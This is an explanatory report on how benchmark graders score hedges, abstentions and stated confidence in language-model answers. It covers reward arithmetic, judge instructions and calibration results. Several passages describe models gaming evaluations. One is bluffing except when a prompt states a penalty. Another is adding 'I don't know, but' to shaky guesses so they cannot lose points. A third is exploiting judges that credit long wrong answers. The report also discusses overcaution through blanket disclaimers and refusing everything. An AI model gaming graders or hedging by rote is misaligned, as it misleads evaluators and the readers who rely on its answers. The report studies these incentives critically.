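Suppose a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and deducts $\lambda$ for a hedge. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p$ for a plain answer and $p-\lambda$ for a hedged one. The plain answer's expected score is higher by $\lambda$ whether the model is 99% sure or 5% sure, so training discourages the hedges readers need as strongly as the ones they don't. A judge that marks answers down for hedging words applies such a penalty even if nobody planned it.

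The penalty can do harm even when the grader also rewards useful hedges. In the earlier invented version of Schulman's scale, the model scores best by hedging when its confidence is between 67% and 80%. Deducting 0.1 from every hedged answer shrinks that range to between 73% and 76%, and deducting more than 0.125 eliminates it. The model then abstains below 75% and answers without hedging above it, so a reader gets no answer when the model is 70% sure and an unhedged answer when it is only 76% sure.

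A charge that depends on the outcome avoids this problem. Suppose that a hedge costs $\lambda$ when the answer is right and earns $\mu$ when it is wrong. The hedged answer then has an expected score of

$$p(1-\lambda)+(1-p)\mu,$$

which is higher than $p$ only when $p<\mu/(\lambda+\mu)$. With both values at 0.2, the model should hedge below 50% confidence. At 30% confidence, a hedged answer earns 0.38 and a plain one 0.30. At 95%, the hedged answer earns 0.77 and the plain one 0.95. As long as $\lambda+\mu$ is no more than 1, a deliberately wrong answer with a hedge never pays more than an honest attempt. This works like a scoring rule with only two levels of confidence, expressed in words.

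### Doubt that the grader cannot see

The main objection to all these designs is that the grader has no measure of the model's uncertainty. "I'm not sure, but adrenaline" might come from a model that names adrenaline every time and adds the phrase by default, or from one that would name an antihistamine on the next attempt. The words and the outcome are the same, so a grader that uses only those must give both answers the same score. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) raises a related worry, that stated confidence may reflect a learned style instead of the model's knowledge.

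For short answers with a reliable checker, outcomes over many answers mostly reveal whether a model's hedges are padding or honest doubt. Under the outcome-based charge, a model that is 95% sure loses 0.18 points on average by hedging, while one that is 30% sure gains 0.08. Training can therefore discourage padding and encourage honest doubt without identifying either in a single answer. With twenty hedged answers from a model, an auditor can usually tell whether its hedged answers are right half the time or 90% of the time.

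But the result depends on which answers are pooled. Suppose a model hedges on every medical question and on no trivia question, and is less accurate in medicine. Across all its answers, the hedges seem informative, but within medicine they don't help a reader decide which answers to check. Liu and Cohan's finding that a phrase's meaning shifts between datasets is another reason to analyse each subject separately.

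Outcomes also can't show whether a model could have done better. A hedge on a right answer may be padding, or the model may have had no way of knowing that it was right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that the second case is common. It reports that confidence measures typically separate right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting errors from 25% to 5% by abstaining meant discarding 52% of the right answers. If that result is typical, a perfectly honest model will hedge on many right answers, and a grader that treats all those hedges as padding will be wrong.

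Some models' internal activity contains information about whether an answer is correct that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity and reach an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where its stated confidence is close to chance. An outcome-based reward should favour using that information, since separating right answers from wrong ones more accurately earns a higher average score.

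A grader could instead estimate the model's doubt directly. GRPO already produces several answers to each question, so measuring their agreement takes little extra computation. But Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, found that different estimates can differ widely for the same text. On a set of very hard questions, the reasoning of QwQ-32B had an average decisiveness of 0.55. Its estimated confidence was 0.82 from its internal activity, 0.70 from resampling and 0.61 from the probabilities of its words. The wording looks much too cautious compared with the first estimate and nearly right compared with the last. But the model answered only 11% of the questions correctly, so its wording was far too confident. A reward for matching any of these estimates would have taught it to sound even more confident.

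Neither approach can score a caveat that makes no prediction about the answer. Whether "Seek medical advice" was worth saying depends on whether the patient needed a doctor and how soon, not on whether adrenaline is the right drug. Reis and colleagues found that chatbots already give firmer referrals in more urgent cases, so a grader with an urgency label for each question could score referrals against that label.

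## How benchmarks, developers and readers treat caveats

Benchmarks are commonly used graders. Many include the judge's exact instructions, so anyone can look up how they score hedging.

### What "I don't know" earns

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks from four public leaderboards. Nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA (multiple-choice science questions), Omni-MATH (competition mathematics), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from over a hundred subjects).

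The exception is WildBench, where a judge rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale and an admission of ignorance can earn some points. The instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues infer from these instructions that "I don't know" may score below a partly invented answer. They didn't submit such replies to the judge, so the size of any gap is unknown.

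Four of the ten benchmarks use a language model to grade answers. Such graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, so a bluff may get credit. This adds to the incentive to guess, since abstaining scores zero on three of the four and probably little on WildBench. If the grader on one of those three marked 5% of wrong answers as correct, a guess with no chance of being right would still score 0.05 points on average.

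The review covers only the benchmarks that get the most attention. HELM, the evaluation project that runs one of the four leaderboards, also has questions whose correct answer is "I don't know", such as ones where a model might guess who planted a bomb from the suspects' religions. But these questions are on its separate safety leaderboard.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues want to change the main benchmarks instead of adding specialised ones. They would include the scoring rule in each question. For example, they might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.

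They also tested how the scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard. The model answers a SimpleQA question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table gives average scores without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
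| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models. When the score penalizes errors, the safeguard helps all four, whether or not the question mentions the penalty, so the penalty itself is most of the reason to use the safeguard. Even without the safeguard, stating the penalty in the question raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, though it did little for Gemini 3 Pro.

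Kalai and colleagues report that the safeguard also helps when the question includes a statement that errors carry no penalty. This is weaker support because they used a different safeguard in this case, one that picks the better of the two answers.

They acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model could learn to be careful whenever a prompt mentions a penalty and go on bluffing everywhere else. Catching that would still require some tests that apply a penalty without stating it.

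The same experiments show that GPT-5-mini was mostly right to abstain. It left 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered, but only 1.5% when the prompt told it to make its best guess. Right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions, and wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed much the same, only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it had first chosen to give.

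### The same hedge under different instructions

SimpleQA's judge grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) includes the judge's full instructions. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up the questions and revised the instructions in *SimpleQA Verified*. The table compares both versions with *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) and AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis.

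| Answer | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | AA-Omniscience | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, "but I'm not sure" | Correct | Correct | Instructions don't settle it | Correct, if the final answer is clear |
| Wrong, with a similar hedge | Incorrect | Incorrect | Instructions don't settle it | Incorrect |
| "I don't know, but it could be A or B" | Incorrect if either is wrong | Not attempted | Not attempted | Incorrect |
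| "I don't know" | Not attempted | Not attempted | Not attempted | Incorrect |

When a SimpleQA question asks for a name, a hedge neither raises nor lowers the grade. One sample answer is a guess that Barack Obama has a child named James, followed by a recommendation to check the latest information. The judge should mark it incorrect despite the generic caveat.

With numbers, however, a hedge can change a wrong answer's grade from incorrect to not attempted, regardless of the model's confidence. In one of the examples, the reference answer is 120,000. An answer of "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted, on the grounds that it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. SimpleQA Verified keeps this rule, which doesn't affect accuracy but does affect any score that penalizes errors more than abstentions.

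Haas and colleagues revised the judge's instructions after looking for answers it graded inconsistently. They had the old judge grade each answer ten times at a setting that makes its output vary a lot, then read the answers whose grades varied most. Soft refusals and hedges were one recurring pattern. Under the new instructions, an answer may mention several candidates only if it eventually settles on one, which the judge then grades. Otherwise the answer counts as not attempted, so that a model gains nothing by listing guesses.

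As written, the revised instructions are more lenient than the original. SimpleQA's instructions give an example answer that offers three possible pairs of names for Obama's daughters, one of them right, and classify it as incorrect. The revised instructions classify a nearly identical answer as not attempted. They are also more consistent. The original permits "hedging and guessing" as long as the answer includes the full reference and nothing that contradicts it, and a judge could read that rule either way.

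Other benchmarks have inherited the ambiguity. *SealQA* (2025) reuses the original wording. *Cortex* (2026) uses a much shorter version, which grades an answer as incorrect if it adds a false claim and as not attempted if it is too vague to make a factual claim. A list of possible names could arguably get either grade.

AA-Omniscience includes a sample answer that starts with a disclaimer of any knowledge of who proposed a philosophical thought experiment, followed by two suggested names, one of them correct. The answer counts as not attempted because of the disclaimer. A model could therefore put "I don't know, but" before every shaky guess and never lose a point for it, even though the reader would still see the guess. It would also earn nothing when the guess was right.

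In Humanity's Last Exam, the judge extracts one final answer and compares only that with the reference. Hedging in the explanation shouldn't affect the grade, but the judge marks an ambiguous final answer wrong.

The coverage answer about anaphylaxis, which lists adrenaline among several drugs, shouldn't pass under any of these instructions, but a judge may not follow them. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) describes small models that judged their own answers and sometimes failed to mark abstentions as abstentions. The researchers switched to GPT-4o-mini, whose grades on 100 answers agreed well with human grades. Wei and colleagues read 300 answers graded by their own judge and disagreed with only two of the grades. Their sample was probably full of easy cases, whereas Haas and colleagues looked for hard ones.

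All these instructions concern short answers, where a caveat adds at most a few words to the fact being graded. Unlike SimpleQA, HealthBench can score a caveat directly, because it grades long medical replies and has physicians' criteria on hedging.

### A combined score that still rewards guessing

SimpleQA's headline number is meant to balance right answers against errors. It is the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers out of all questions, and right answers out of those attempted. With $c$ right answers, $i$ wrong ones and $n$ questions not attempted, it equals

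$$F=\frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}.$$

Wei and colleagues warn that this score always rewards a guess with a better than even chance of being right. The true threshold is lower. Attempting one more question adds exactly 1 to the denominator whether the answer is right or wrong, and it adds $2p$ to the numerator on average, where $p$ is the chance of being right. The guess raises the expected score whenever

$$p>\frac{F}{2}.$$

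Haas and colleagues use the same formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 13 models they tested, at 55.6%, so a guess would have raised its score at any confidence above 28%. Weaker models benefit from even less confident guesses. For Claude Opus 4, which scored 28.3%, the threshold was 14%.

Under SimpleQA Verified's rules, listing several candidate answers leaves the score unchanged, just as abstaining does. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had three equally likely candidates, it would score higher on average by picking one at random than by listing all three or abstaining.

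### Equal weight for errors and right answers

Wei and colleagues also suggested subtracting a fixed penalty for each error, which avoids this problem. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, software and other fields. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention earns nothing, as does a nearly complete answer at the wrong level of detail. The total is scaled to run from −100 to 100.

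Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in November 2025, at 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have come fourth. The table shows how the size of the penalty changes the ranking of four of the models. Its figures are approximate because they are calculated from rounded accuracies and error rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1 |
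|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 36 | 20 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 39 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 16 | 5 | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 39 | 14 | −10 |

GPT-5 had more than twice as many right answers as Haiku but ranked below it under the benchmark's penalty. Halving the penalty would have put GPT-5 well ahead. Jackson and colleagues mention this as a possible change, partly because a model that refuses everything shouldn't rank so high. Neither penalty is right for every use, since a reader who can check answers easily would prefer GPT-5, while one who can't might prefer Haiku.

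The prompt given to every model stated that admitting ignorance was better than a wrong answer, but not by how much. Some of the differences between models may therefore come from how they interpreted that sentence and not from how well they could detect their own limits.

### Stated confidence on very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam scores confidence separately from correctness. The model gives an explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and the judge records 100% if the confidence is missing. The benchmark reports accuracy and a calibration error, which resembles expected calibration error (ECE) but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, then takes the square root of the average.

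In early 2025, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89%. At that accuracy, a model that was certain of every answer would have had an error of 97%, so GPT-4o was close to claiming certainty on every answer. DeepSeek-R1 was somewhat better calibrated, with an error of 73%, compared with the 91.5% it would have had if it had been certain of every answer.

Calibration error on this test falls as accuracy rises, even if a model always states full confidence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. A model with that accuracy that stated 100% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of only about 26%. To show progress in calibration, a developer would need to compare a model's error with that of an always-certain model of the same accuracy.

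Some doubt about the reference answers is also reasonable. The benchmark's makers estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. A model that is sure of the science might therefore be right to state less than 100% confidence that its answer will match the reference.

### What developers ask for and what models do

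The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 version ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. OpenAI's summary of the hallucination research adds that, under the Model Spec, it is better to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency.

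Like the order in Schulman's scale, this ranking doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it answers. It also leaves out right answers buried in needless caveats.

Developers differ in whether their published scores penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues say that Google used plain accuracy as the headline figure for SimpleQA when it announced Gemini 3, contrary to the intentions of SimpleQA's makers. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a technical report that accompanied the model, for a "net score" that adds 1 for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one, the same penalty as in AA-Omniscience.

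Abstention rates differ enormously between models. Haas and colleagues published these results for SimpleQA Verified in 2025:

| Model | Right | Not attempted | Right, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 1.1% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 5.4% | 53.8% |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 3.5% | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 64.5% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 59.6% | 42.8% |

They misleadingly label the share of questions not attempted "Hedged". That share includes every plain "I don't know" and leaves out hedged answers that still give a name, so it doesn't measure how often a model uses hedging words.

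These numbers alone don't show how a model was rewarded in training. GPT-5 Mini abstained eleven times as often as GPT-5, but OpenAI may have rewarded both the same way. Under the same threshold penalty, a model that knows less will have confidence below the threshold more often. This doesn't explain o4-mini as easily, because it rarely abstained although it knew about as little as GPT-5 Mini. Something in the training probably changed between o4-mini and GPT-5 Mini, but it could have been the reward, the examples the model learned from, or a general instruction to be careful. Only a developer who trained two copies with different rewards, and kept everything else the same, could tell which.

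Abstention rates also depend on test settings. OpenAI reported that GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions, but Kalai and colleagues later measured 63.2% for what appears to be the same model. A ten-point gap between two models in separate reports may therefore reflect little real difference between them.

### What readers take from an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) gives some reason to worry that readers don't respond sensibly to doubt, although careful grading of caveats assumes they do. People saw a model's answers with its standard explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Their estimates were much less well calibrated than the model's own confidence, on both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Much of the error came from high estimates for answers that were often wrong.

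The model's standard explanations therefore left out useful information it had about its own reliability. This fits *MetaFaith*'s finding that models tend to sound decisive even when they are very unsure. The omission also means good calibration on a benchmark doesn't help a reader who never sees the confidence score.

Kalai and colleagues argue that it is sometimes better to withhold a doubtful answer, particularly from users who disregard low-confidence warnings. EMBER's human graders also ignored hedges, and were right to, because they had a reference answer to check against. An ordinary reader who ignores a hedge has no reference answer and misses the only sign that the answer might be wrong.

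Generic disclaimers and specific doubt should affect such a reader differently. Take an invented case in which a model gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and a reader accepts 90% of whatever they see:

| Caveats | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 27 |
| A disclaimer on every answer, cutting acceptance to 80% | 56 | 24 |
| Doubt on 20 answers, 15 of them wrong, cutting acceptance of those to 50% | 61 | 21 |

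The blanket disclaimer makes readers more cautious about everything, so they miss seven right answers and avoid three wrong ones. With the specific doubt, they miss two right answers and avoid six wrong ones. A study that measured only whether caveats lower trust would count the blanket disclaimer as a success. To tell the two apart, the study would need to measure acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, and run long enough for readers to notice if the same disclaimer appeared every time.
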